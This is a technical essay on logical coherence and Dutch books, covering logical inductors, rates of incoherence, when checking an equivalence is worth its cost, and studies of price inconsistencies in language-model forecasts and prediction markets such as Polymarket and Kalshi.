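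That counts strongly in its favour, since a badly chosen criterion would be unlikely to have so many welcome consequences. But the main guarantees concern limits, or what happens after some unknown day, so they do little to explain what is wrong with a price gap today. The program also lacks some of the remaining properties, such as efficiency and the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

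#### Why polynomial time?

The threat of exploitation doesn't show which standard a rational agent has to meet. One could reply that Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, and that their construction also works with other limits on the traders, but each limit produces a different standard.

No polynomial-time program can be a logical inductor for arithmetic. If the criterion were a universal norm, any agent that runs such a program would therefore violate it, even if the agent only ever met much slower adversaries.

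A more plausible requirement is that an agent be safe from adversaries somewhat weaker than itself. For choices, the agent needs only a small advantage. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that it needs only the running time of the hypotheses multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, it does need some advantage. A person or company could choose the class of adversaries by asking who is likely to trade with them, but the standard would then be a matter of prudence and would change with the market.

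#### Why only the long run?

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory of logical inductors for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. An agent can satisfy the logical induction criterion and still have terrible prices for an arbitrarily long time.

Oesterheld and his co-authors reply in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that no theory can tell us, for problems in general, how to make the best use of ten hours on a given computer, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture with a colleague. They argue that the most we can therefore require is that an agent learns. For example, it must eventually treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets, but it need not do so at the outset.

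This explains why a completely general standard has to be about the long run, but it doesn't justify bad prices where a short-run standard is available. The agent that prices sentences from a fixed list of 10,000 scenarios gives the same price to any two sentences with the same truth table from its first day, while a logical inductor can fail to do this for a million days. A designer could reasonably demand both short-run and long-run safety, and the criterion supplies only long-run safety.

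#### What about an agent that never trades?

An agent that refuses every bet can't lose money, whatever it thinks the tickets are worth. The theory of logical induction excludes this agent by definition, because it models the reasoner as a market maker who must buy and sell at the listed prices. This obligation is reasonable if the prices are meant to reveal what the agent believes, as they were when Ms A questioned Mr B. But then exploitation is only a symptom of inconsistent beliefs, as it was for Ramsey, and the threat of it gives an agent no practical reason to make its prices agree if the agent is free to refuse bets.

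The theory of choices gives a better answer. Suppose that in every round the agent can accept a certain 15 cents or decline and get nothing. An agent that always declines fails the standard, which requires a long-run average of at least 15 cents. Refusing to trade is therefore safe from Dutch books but still irrational when it means passing up sure gains. The guarantee covers single options, so it would require the agent to accept Elga's two bets if they were offered as a package with a sure profit of $5. It doesn't directly settle what the agent should do when the bets arrive in separate rounds.

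Neither theory answers the whole objection. The logical induction criterion makes the prices of equivalent sentences converge, but it assumes that the agent has to trade. Bounded inductive rationality explains what is wrong with never trading but doesn't constrain those prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, who proposed it, list as an open question whether it can be modified to imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

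## How much a price gap can cost, and when checking is worth it

By the Dutch book theorem, an agent is incoherent whether it prices two equivalent sentences 1 cent or 90 cents apart. The size of the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the adversary can choose the stake. An agent loses $100 on ten thousand pairs with a 1-cent gap, but only 90 cents on one pair with a 90-cent gap. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests how well language models learn from evidence, uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test.

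Yet some incoherence hardly matters. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) note that rounding coherent probabilities to either ten decimal places or two can make them incoherent, and ask whether both results are equally defective. To compare such cases, they divide the sure loss by a measure of the amounts wagered. An agent's rate of incoherence is the largest such ratio that an adversary can force.

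### Three rates for one gap

Seidenfeld and colleagues measure a wager by its escrow, the money a bettor would have to set aside to cover it. For a single bet, this is the most the bettor can lose. For several bets, the simplest choice is to add these amounts.

The agent prices the two long sentences about fifty businesses at 60 cents for A and 45 cents for B. It buys A, so it can lose 60 cents on that ticket. It sells B for 45 cents and may owe a dollar, so it can lose 55 cents there. The adversary, on the other side of both trades, can lose 40 cents on A and 45 cents on B. A neutral measure counts the face value of each ticket, regardless of who could lose money.

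| Rate | Amount for A | Amount for B | Total | 15 cents divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rate of loss | 60 cents | 55 cents | $1.15 | 0.13 |
| Adversary's rate of gain | 40 cents | 45 cents | $0.85 | 0.18 |
| Neutral rate | 100 cents | 100 cents | $2.00 | 0.075 |

Trading more of one ticket than of the other would lower all three rates. For a gap of *g* dollars between two equivalent sentences, the rate of loss is *g*/(1 + *g*), the rate of gain is *g*/(1 − *g*) and the neutral rate is *g*/2. These rates depend only on the gap, so prices of 20 and 5 cents are as bad as 60 and 45. As the gap approaches a dollar, the rate of loss and the neutral rate approach one half, while the rate of gain grows without limit because the adversary risks almost nothing.

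An agent that must keep every possible loss covered can cover about 870 pairs with $1,000, and it loses about $130 on them. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the same rate-of-loss formula for a different fault, where a forecaster's current probabilities differ from the ones it expects to have after updating. If the two sets of probabilities differ by at most *D* on any event, an adversary can take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the forecaster's wealth as a sure loss.

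For mathematical sentences, Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer the neutral rate. A true mathematical sentence has only one possible outcome, so an agent that sells a $1 ticket on it for 99 cents is certain to lose 1 cent and can't lose more. Its rate of loss is 1/1 = 1. An agent that sells the ticket for 10 cents loses 90 cents out of a possible 90, so its rate of loss is also 1. The rate is 1 at any price below a dollar and zero at a dollar. The neutral rates, 0.01 and 0.90, give a more sensible comparison. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also uses a neutral rate, defined as the profit an adversary can guarantee per dollar of total stake.

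### Learning from an incoherent start

Seidenfeld and colleagues use these rates to answer Savage's challenge about the digit of pi. They concede that any price strictly between zero and a dollar on a mathematical sentence is incoherent, and propose that the agent lower its rate of incoherence by computing. They prefer this to Garber and Gaifman's approach of weakening the logic, because an agent's ignorance need not match the gaps in any weakened logic.

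Their example is someone who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 and wants the next digit. A square that just fits inside a circle covers 2/π of its area, so a random point in the circle lands in the square with that probability. The person starts with probability spread evenly over every possible value of this proportion, which is incoherent because mathematics allows only one value. The person then updates on random points in the ordinary way. After 10¹⁶ points, with a fraction of about 0.63661977 landing in the square, the person is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the next digit is 2. By then, the neutral rate for a price on that sentence is below 0.001. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the neutral rate tends to zero in such cases, provided that the person's probabilities for the data, given each possible value, are coherent.

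Random sampling is an impractical way to compute pi, but it works on truth tables. An agent can check random rows to see whether A and B ever differ. If 1,000 rows show no difference, it can be about 95 per cent confident that they differ in fewer than 0.3 per cent of rows. If it also thinks all rows are equally likely to describe the town, a 15-cent price gap is hard to defend. But many mathematical equivalences can't be sampled this way. The only useful evidence for them is a partly finished proof, and it's unclear what the probabilities for such evidence should be.

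An incoherent agent may also have to price something new before it has repaired its old prices. Suppose that exactly one sentence on a list of *n* is true, and that the agent's prices for them, p₁ to pₙ, add up to *q* dollars. A new contract pays x₁ dollars if the first sentence is true, x₂ if the second is, and so on, with the payments in ascending order. Seidenfeld and colleagues call μ = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ the contract's pseudo-expectation. The agent avoids raising its rate of loss if it prices the contract as follows:

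- If *q* = 1, the price is μ.
- If *q* > 1, the price is between μ − (*q* − 1)xₙ and μ − (*q* − 1)x₁, and also between x₁ and xₙ.
- If *q* < 1, the price is at least μ plus (1 − *q*) times the average of all the payments except the largest, and at most μ plus (1 − *q*) times the average of all except the smallest.

Because A and B are equivalent, exactly one of A and not-B is true. Suppose the agent prices A at 60 cents and not-B at 55, so that *q* is 1.15. A new contract pays $2 if A is true and $1 if it is false. Its pseudo-expectation is $1.75, but the permitted prices run from $1.45 to $1.60, the prices a coherent agent would set if it thought A had a 45 or a 60 per cent chance of being true. At $1.75, an adversary could sell the agent the contract and a ticket on not-B for $2.30, and would pay back $2 whether or not A is true. The agent's rate of loss would rise from 0.13 to 0.30/1.30,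 or 0.23.

To use the rule in this example, the agent has to know that exactly one of A and not-B is true, but if it knows that, it could just correct the prices. The rule is more useful to an agent that knows its prices conflict but has too many to correct at once.

### What an agent gains by narrowing the gap

Staffel has argued for capping each bet at 1 dollar instead of limiting the total. De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the largest sure loss under this cap equals the smallest total change that would make the prices coherent. For A and B, both amounts are 15 cents. The agent could lower A to 45 cents, raise B to 60, or set both to any price in between. Moving the prices only 5 cents closer together still cuts the largest sure loss by 5 cents, so the agent benefits from approaching coherence even if it never gets there. According to *Sharp and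 Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved the equality in 2015, and researchers compute such measures by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

The choice of limit matters when an agent has many faults. An agent with 15-cent gaps on a thousand unrelated pairs has a neutral rate of 0.075, the same as an agent with one such gap, because the loss and the stakes both grow a thousandfold. With a cap on each bet, the largest sure loss rises from 15 cents to $150. The capped measure is better for judging an agent's prices as a whole, while the neutral rate measures how bad its worst fault is.

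Moving towards coherence can also improve accuracy. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between an agent's prices and the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. At prices of 0.60 and 0.45, the agent scores 0.4625 if A and B are true and 0.5625 if they are false. Moving both prices to 0.525 lowers these scores to 0.45125 and 0.55125, so the agent improves by 0.01125 without needing to know whether A is true.

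Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts that there is always some such path, but objects that a smaller sure loss need not mean better decisions. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads. He correctly gives heads a probability of 0.2 but also gives tails 0.2. The nearest coherent probabilities, measured by squared distance, are 0.5 and 0.5. Joshua then uses his probability for heads to choose between two gambles. The first pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second pays −1 and 6. At 0.2 he picks the second gamble, which is worth 4.6 on average. At 0.5 he can no longer be Dutch-booked, but he picks the first gamble, which is worth only 3.8. He should have kept 0.2 for heads and raised tails to 0.8.

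Price gaps have the same problem. If the evidence supports 60 cents for both A and B, a trader who knows this can buy B at 45 cents and make 15 cents on average. An agent that closes the gap by lowering A to 45 cents removes the sure loss, but the trader can now buy both tickets and make 30 cents on average. To address this, Konek proposes measuring directly how well probabilities guide choices. If this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

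Babic also worries that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. An agent that applies the standard updating rule to incoherent probabilities can become more or less incoherent depending on what it happens to learn. In reply, De Bona and Staffel propose a different rule, under which the agent plans its updates to add as little as possible to its sure loss. For coherent agents, this rule is the same as the standard one.

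### The price of a proof

An agent that doesn't know A and B are equivalent can't calculate its rate of incoherence from the gap between their prices. It first has to decide whether checking if they are equivalent is worth the effort.

Hacking gave an example of such a decision in his 1967 paper. A bettor has to compare two products of binary numbers and can bet on one of three answers. A correct bet pays $4 on one answer and $2 on either of the others. Each step of the calculation costs 25 cents. If the bettor gives the $4 answer a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.4, any guess is worth 80 cents on average. Someone who knew the answer would always win, and would collect an average of 0.2 × $4 + 0.8 × $2 = $2.40. Calculating therefore adds $1.60, so it is worth doing if it takes at most six steps, which cost $1.50.

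The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind, also in 1967. Suppose an agent can learn the answer to a question before it makes a choice, and that it will update by the standard rule and then choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Good's theorem says that if the answer is free, the agent can expect, by its present probabilities, to do at least as well by learning it as by choosing now. It can expect to do strictly better if some possible answer with a probability above zero would change its choice.

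Proofs aren't free, so Pettigrew subtracts their cost. If learning the answer costs *r*, the agent ought to learn it when

*r* < (expected utility of choosing after learning) − (expected utility of choosing now).

For Hacking's bettor, the right-hand side is $1.60. By this test, a logic teacher who is unsure of a simple law is at fault because checking it would take a few seconds, while a first-year student might reasonably have better uses for the time. The test also explains why Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents, for whom *r* is always zero.

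Pettigrew adds a version for agents whose prices don't fix a probability for every personally possible world. Such an agent must check only if the inequality holds for every set of weights that fits its prices. Suppose A and B are now mathematical sentences, still priced at 60 and 45 cents. A trader offers to sell the agent 2,000 tickets on A and buy 2,000 on B, and the agent may refuse. For a fee, a program will tell the agent whether A and B have the same truth value.

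| Weights that fit the prices | Chance that A and B agree | Expected gain from checking, per pair | Expected gain on 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little agreement as possible | 5% | 0.75 cents | $15 |
| As much agreement as possible | 85% | 12.75 cents | $255 |

The agent gains from checking because it will then refuse the trade if the sentences agree and accept it if they differ. If the fee is less than $15, it ought to check. If the fee is more than $255, checking isn't worth it under any weights that fit the agent's prices. Between those amounts, Pettigrew's rule permits either choice. The range is wide because two prices give very little information about how the sentences are related.

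Pettigrew proves a similar result for accuracy, which gives even an agent that never trades an incentive to reason. But the agent has to put a dollar value on accuracy. If it would pay $100 to lower its Brier score by 1, the improvement of 0.01125 is worth about $1.13 to it.

### When neither side should search

The previous example assumed that the agent already had an offer. An agent that posts prices for anyone to trade on has to estimate who will trade. Its expected loss from a gap is the product of the size of the gap, the number of pairs it will trade, the chance that the sentences are equivalent, and the chance that, if they are, someone who knows it will come to trade.

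Suppose the agent can find out whether A and B are equivalent by spending $100 on computing. It will trade at most 2,000 pairs, so a 15-cent gap puts $300 at risk. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A and B are equivalent and, if they are, a 5 per cent chance that it will meet someone who has learned this in some other way. Its expected loss from not checking is 0.20 × 0.05 × $300 = $3, so it shouldn't check.

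An adversary that notices the gap has much more to gain from the same proof, because it can exploit the gap itself instead of waiting for a well-informed stranger to come along. If it also puts the chance of equivalence at 20 per cent, the search is worth 0.20 × $300 = $60 to it. That is still less than the $100 the search costs, so it shouldn't search either, and the gap stays open even though neither side has made a mistake.

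If the computing cost falls to $50, the adversary has a reason to search, and the agent's best policy depends on what the adversary does. Leave other informed traders aside:

- If the adversary is certain to search, the agent's expected loss is $60, so the agent should spend $50 to check before it posts its prices.
- If the agent is certain to check, any gap that remains is between sentences that are not equivalent, so the adversary should save its $50.
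- If the adversary never searches, the agent has no reason to check, and the adversary should start searching again.

In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random: the agent checks one time in five, and the adversary searches five times in six when it sees a gap. A gap that is still open then has a one-in-six chance of being between equivalent sentences, so a search is worth $50 to the adversary, the same as its cost. If the agent doesn't check, it expects to lose five-sixths of $60, which is also $50. The agent could remove the adversary's reason to search by trading only 1,600 pairs, since a search would then be worth $48, less than its cost.

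The adversary can also spread its costs over several victims. If ten agents have posted the same prices with the same limits, a proof is worth $600 to the adversary on average, so it will search even at $100. Each agent can now expect to lose $60, which is less than the cost of a check, so none should pay for one alone, even though each will lose $300 if the sentences are equivalent. They could share a proof for $10 each. If they don't, and trading less would cost an agent at least $60, the agent can be right to remain open to a sure loss even when it knows an adversary is looking for it.

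The imbalance is greatest when the adversary has built the equivalence, as in the prime trap. The 30 years of processor time that went into factoring RSA-896 would cost about $263,000 at an assumed dollar an hour. The agent would need more than 580,000 pairs at risk to justify that cost with a 45-cent gap. Under the inequality, factoring the number is almost never worthwhile, and refusing the trade is much cheaper.

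### The cost of deciding

To apply the inequality, an agent has to estimate the chance of equivalence, the likely cost of a proof and the chance of meeting someone who has one. These estimates take time and computing too. So does deciding whether they are worth making, and deciding whether that decision is worth making, and so on without end. This regress may be the paradox that Savage suspected.

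Pettigrew's version for incomplete probabilities makes the problem worse, because the weights cover every combination of truth values, and twenty sentences can have more than a million combinations. An agent could easily take longer to work out whether it should look for a proof than to find the proof.

The agent may also have to decide again partway through. Suppose Hacking's bettor expects the calculation to take six steps and pays $1.50, then finds that it needs six more and that he has learned nothing useful yet. The first $1.50 is gone whatever he does, and another $1.50 would still buy him an expected gain of $1.60, so he continues. If this happens once more, he will have paid $4.50 for an answer that brings in $2.40 on average. Each decision satisfied the inequality, given what he expected at the time, but he has lost money he could have kept by guessing. The series resembles a money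 pump with no adversary. He could avoid it by learning from his first bad estimate or by sticking to a limit set in advance.

One answer to the regress is that the inequality is a standard for judging agents, who need not calculate with it. A bettor who stops at the right moment on a hunch has done nothing wrong. De Bona and Staffel take this view of their own updating rule, which identifies good updates but doesn't provide a way to find them. This view answers the charge of paradox, because an agent can meet the standard without first proving that it does. But it doesn't help an agent decide whether to check.

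Such an agent can use a fixed policy, such as spending up to a cent checking any pair with more than $10 at risk. If a designer spends $500 choosing the policy and the agent applies it to a million pairs, the cost of deciding is a twentieth of a cent per pair. The policy will be wrong about some pairs, and the agent could identify them only by making the estimates the policy was meant to avoid. The designer also had to stop comparing policies at some point, without calculating whether that was the best time to stop.

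## Price gaps measured in language models and prediction markets

Researchers have measured price gaps in language models, whose stated probabilities can serve as ticket prices, and in prediction markets, where people trade real tickets on future events. In both settings, many logically linked sentences have separate prices. Most of the links in these studies are easy to see once the two sentences are side by side. The results therefore show how often agents fail to make simple comparisons, but provide little evidence about equivalences that take a long computation to find.

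### An imaginary adversary for language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested eight language models on questions about future events. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write others from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into sets of logically related questions, and a language model filtered out sets that lacked the intended relation. Each tested model answered every question separately, without seeing the related ones.

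Only one of the ten checks, Paraphrase, concerns equivalent questions. The others cover relations such as negation, implication and conditional probability. To score a violation, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves its price as people buy or sell. Under their rule, a trader who moves the price of a sentence from *p* to *r* gains ln(*r*/*p*) dollars if the sentence is true and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Their formula for negation, rewritten for two equivalent sentences priced at *p* and *q*, is

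−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

When the two sentences are priced at 60 and 45 cents, the trader does best by moving both prices to 52.6 cents. If the sentences are true, it loses 13.2 cents on the first and gains 15.5 on the second. If they are false, it gains 17.1 cents on the first and loses 14.8 on the second. Either way it makes 2.3 cents, much less than the 15 cents in earlier examples, because the prices move against it as it trades.

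A set of forecasts fails a check if the sure profit is at least 1 cent. Equivalent sentences priced near 50 cents fail if their prices differ by about 10 cents or more. The check is stricter near 0 and 100 cents, so prices of 1 and 5 cents fail although prices of 48 and 52 cents pass. The check allows smaller profits because a model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different runs.

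The results for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, include these:

| Check | What the forecasts have to satisfy | Failures on forecasting-site questions | Failures on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | A sentence and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Consequence | A sentence is no more probable than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
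| And-or | *P* and *Q* add up to the same as "*P* or *Q*" and "*P* and *Q*" | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | *P* times "*Q* given *P*" equals "*P* and *Q*" | 41% | 66% |

The average sure profit on the Paraphrase check was 6 to 7 cents, about what a trader could make if the two wordings were priced at 63 and 37 cents. A language model judged whether the wordings were equivalent, so some of the failures may come from rewordings that slightly changed the question. The Consequence check only requires two forecasts to be in the right order, which is much easier than making them equal, so its lower failure rates don't show that the model was better at implication.

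More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. Across models, the combined arbitrage score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Some of this reflects general ability, because error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. A forecaster could pass the Paraphrase check perfectly by answering 50 per cent to everything, and on the news questions that check alone was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.13. The conditional check had a correlation of 0.71 on the same questions.

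### Newer models and the effect of the prompt

*Dutch Books for Language Models* tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on predicting a stock's next-day return. It divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into fourteen events that are neither certain nor impossible. In one badly incoherent set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave a probability of 0.8167 to the return falling in either one. At these prices, separate $1 tickets on the two ranges cost 3.3 cents less in total than a $1 ticket on the combined range, although the payout is the same.

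The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. At the neutral rate described in the last section, those profits correspond to price gaps of about 0.4 and 40 cents between two equivalent sentences. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although more coherent models tended to be more accurate. All the questions concerned stock returns, so the ranking might not hold for other subjects.

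In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it received all fourteen questions in one prompt. It could apparently work out consistent answers but did not do so when the questions came one at a time, much like the people with fragmented knowledge whom Elga and Rayo describe. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore treats coherence within a single conversation as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate ones.

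Irrelevant remarks widened the gaps. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the incoherence, and saying that the writer's gut feeling was around 70 per cent had one of the largest effects. Random variation between runs explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five runs. An adversary who can choose the wording of a prompt may therefore be able to create gaps as well as look for them.

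These profits are hypothetical because no one can trade at these probabilities. A company that let a model post prices and trade on them could lose real money, but it could reduce that risk by putting related questions in the same prompt or setting margins, as earlier sections suggested.

### Making forecasts agree

Paleka and colleagues also tried replacing a model's forecasts with the prices the imaginary trader would move them to. With GPT-4o-mini, this made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction. It did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

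Even the consistency gain was incomplete. Suppose a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. Correcting the question's forecast against the first paraphrase gives about 0.55, but correcting the first paraphrase against the second gives about 0.65, so the question and its first paraphrase still disagree. Repeating the correction helps, but each round doubles the number of forecasts the model has to make, so four rounds take sixteen.

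Accuracy didn't improve, even though moving prices of 60 and 45 cents to 52.5 lowered the total Brier score in the last section's example, whether the sentences were true or false. That total covers both sentences, but a user usually wants the answer to only one question. If the sentences are true, someone who asked only the first gets a worse answer after its price falls from 60 cents to 52.5.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it 1,587 recent questions, together with negations, alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of each. They then trained a smaller language model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and revise the probabilities. In this table, a negative number is an improvement:

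| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that should equal 1 | Change in violations of implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to consistent forecasts by formula | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation did less for accuracy than averaging, which removed only about half. Without the reasoning as input, the trained model's improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7 per cent, about the same as the formula's. Most of the model's gain therefore came from comparing evidence. An inconsistency is a sign that at least one forecast needs another look, but it doesn't show which one.

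Training on outcomes can also make a model more consistent without any correction afterwards. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training did not target consistency.

### Related questions on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. A "yes" ticket on a question pays a dollar if the event happens, and a "no" ticket pays a dollar if it does not. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for arbitrage in Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. A market here is a group of one or more questions about a single event, such as which candidate will win.

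Arbitrage between separate markets is closest to the problem of equivalent sentences. Saguillo and colleagues looked for a group of outcomes in one market that comes true exactly when some group in another market does. A typical pair is "the Democrat wins the state" and "the Democrat wins by one of the listed margins". If the two groups have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper group along with all the contracts that pay if the more expensive group does not come true.

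The study covered 10,237 markets, which form more than 52 million pairs. To make the search manageable, Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic with the same end date. This left about 48,600 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly all of them, 46,360, were pairs of political markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers also reduced large markets to their four most-traded outcomes plus "anything else". A language model then listed the possible combinations of results for each pair.

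The model classed 1,576 of those election pairs as dependent. An automatic test for matching groups cut the number to 374, and a manual check left 13. The model often confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or treated the result in a swing state as settling the national one. It flagged only one pair outside the election group, and that pair did not meet the definition.

Price gaps between the linked markets were usually rare and small. One pair of markets had no opportunities to make at least 5 cents on the dollar. The other pairs had a median of eight such opportunities, though one had 6,630. The opportunities mostly appeared when trading was thin, and the maximum profit from each averaged around $100.

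Saguillo and colleagues then searched the trading records for people who had bought matching tickets at a profit:

| Where the linked tickets were | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Different outcomes in the same market | $29.0 million |
| Two separate markets | $0.1 million |

The total profit was about $39.6 million. The profits listed for trades across separate markets add up to about $95,000, or a quarter of one per cent of that. Links within a market are obvious because Polymarket groups the outcomes, whereas someone has to discover the links between markets. The small share fits the idea that equivalences are harder to exploit when they are harder to find, but it is weak evidence. The search left out most pairs of markets, all larger combinations and every one-way implication, so it could have missed other profits.

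### From a gap to a profit

The profits found in trading records depend on what counts as arbitrage. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules than Saguillo and colleagues to the same twelve months and found $291,424 in profit. That is about a hundredth of the $29.0 million that Saguillo and colleagues attributed to arbitrage between different outcomes in the same market.

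Saguillo and colleagues included trades that left out unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing tickets would have cost. Someone who buys tickets on every likely winner for 90 cents has probably made a good bet, but can still lose it all. The purchases could also be some time apart, so the trader may have faced risk between the first and the last. Gebele and colleagues counted only complete sets of tickets bought within ten minutes, or sets exchanged through Polymarket for something worth more within about ten seconds of purchase.

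This exchange is between bundles with equal payouts. If exactly one of three candidates will win, "no" tickets on the first two pay a total of $1 if either of them wins and $2 if the third does. A dollar in cash plus a "yes" ticket on the third pays the same. Before the result is known, Polymarket lets traders swap the two "no" tickets for the cash and the "yes" ticket, but not the reverse.

In hours sampled during April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 gaps that a trader could have exploited with the available swap and 2,098 that needed the missing one. More than half the gaps they timed lasted at least 50 minutes. Without the swap, a trader has to hold a complete set until settlement, which ties up money. Swaps produced 97 per cent of the $1.12 million in profit that they identified over the whole study. The two bundles are equivalent in either direction, so traders mainly needed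 a way to exchange one for the other before settlement.

Tying up money also lowers prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a position that would earn 4.2 per cent if it paid out, but would lock up the trader's money for most of a year. Traders may leave such a ticket priced below a dollar even if they are sure it will pay. Two equivalent tickets can therefore have different prices if one settles later.

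Trading fees cancel the profit from smaller gaps. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time of Saguillo and colleagues' study. Kalshi, a rival regulated in the United States, charges 7 cents times *p*(1 − *p*), rounded up, on a ticket priced at *p* dollars, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). Before rounding, trading one ticket at 60 cents and another at 45 would cost 3.4 cents in fees, leaving most of the 15-cent gap. Two trades near 50 cents would cost 3.5 cents, more than a 3-cent gap would earn.

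### Questions that only look equivalent

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten prediction market platforms. Billions of pairs were possible, so they matched events by category and date, picked the twenty closest in meaning to each one, and had a language model compare their settlement rules. About 6 per cent of events had an equivalent or logically related event on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices were typically inconsistent by 2 to 4 per cent after fees and other trading costs.

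Questions that look identical can have different settlement rules. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered tickets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket the one at LaGuardia Airport. The matching program and the human checker both missed the difference. A trader who buys "yes" on one platform and "no" on the other for a total of 97 cents makes 3 cents if the questions are equivalent. If the questions differ and neither ticket pays, the trader loses all 97 cents, about the profit from 32 successful pairs.

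Markets on the 2024 presidential election had a similar problem. Polymarket settled its ticket on Donald Trump when the news networks declared a winner, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Before election night, the prices differed by about 3 cents on average after trading costs, and at times by 7. Gebele and Matthes treat "yes" on Polymarket and "no" on Kalshi as a combination that always pays, but they acknowledge that neither ticket would have paid if the networks had declared Trump the loser and he had taken office anyway. This was very unlikely, but it means the gap was not quite a sure profit.

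Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always took the equivalent pair with the highest annual return and held it to settlement. The trader's money grew by 1,219 per cent in 800 days, over fifteen trades. This simulated return shows that the gaps were large relative to the modelled costs, but no one earned it. The model also assumes that the trader can legally use every platform, which may not be true for many real traders.

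### Market makers that remove arbitrage

A market maker can also find and correct inconsistent prices before anyone profits from them. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) designed one in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* and tested it on bets from a play-money market that Yahoo ran for the 2010 US college basketball tournament. The tournament's 63 games had 2⁶³ possible outcomes, about nine quintillion. People could bet on sentences such as "Duke wins more games than Cornell", whose price should depend on the prices of many other sentences.

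The program relies on coherent prices being weighted averages of possible tournament results. It starts with a few complete results and finds the weights that bring their average closest to the current prices. A general-purpose solver then finds another possible result that would improve the fit, and the program adds it to the list and repeats. Once the program is close enough to the best fit, it moves the market to the coherent prices. In effect, the market maker makes the arbitrage trade itself and keeps the profit.

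Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets and allowed up to 30 minutes for each correction. The first full correction finished only after 45 games were over, when 262,144 outcomes were still possible. From then on, the forecasts for individual questions were typically 38 per cent more accurate, on a logarithmic measure, than those of a market maker that used only quick, partial checks. Over the whole tournament, the typical improvement was about 3 per cent. A faster computer or a longer time limit would have allowed corrections to start earlier. Until the first full correction, when the most outcomes were still possible, the market relied on the partial checks, and an adversary could exploit any gap they missed.

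Researchers have since looked for cases where the computation is easier. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) gives the example of a US election in which either party can win each of fifty states, so there are 2⁵⁰ outcomes and a different ticket for every set of outcomes. The paper cites a proof that exact pricing under the most common market-making rule is #P-hard in settings like this, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the truth-table rows that make a sentence true. It remains #P-hard even if the market allows only a few simple types of ticket.

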